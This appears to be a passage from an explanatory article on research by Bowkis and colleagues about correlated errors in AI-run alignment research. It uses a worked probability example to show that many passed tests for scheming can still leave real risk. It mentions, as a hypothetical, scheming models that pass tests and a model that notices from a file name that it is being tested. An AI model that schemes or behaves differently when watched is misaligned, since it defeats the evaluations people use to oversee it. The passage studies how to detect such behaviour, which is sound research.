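An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the system is scheming. A safe system would pass every test, while a schemer would pass each one half the time. After ten passes, someone who treats the tests as independent will put the chance of scheming at 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory behind the tests is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass all of them, the correct figure is about 9 percent.

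A thousand copies could run a thousand such tests. Someone who treated the tests as independent would become practically certain that the system was safe, but the correct probability that it was unsafe would still be about 9 percent. Research would have sped up a hundredfold by any count of papers or experiments, while barely changing what is known about the system's safety. To lower the probability, some copies would have to test the theory itself or devise tests that don't depend on it.

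People make this mistake too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. Physicists also had decades to correct their error, but a developer that wrongly judges a superintelligence to be safe may not get a second attempt.

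Their argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how strongly the errors of AI copies are related in alignment research. The argument is also much weaker for problems that have a good independent test. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason their own success with measurable failures may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Even for measurable failures, they did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

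Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out how serious the problem is. Researchers could test how well AI agents forecast sets of related events, which requires the same skill as combining related evidence. They could also have one team of agents plant errors in a collection of papers and see how many a second team finds.

Another of their proposals would reduce how much people have to read. Agents would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what they had learned from it. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved. If this worked, a few human reviewers could keep up with thousands of copies, but they would still have to judge whether the new studies rested on the same mistaken assumption as the old ones.
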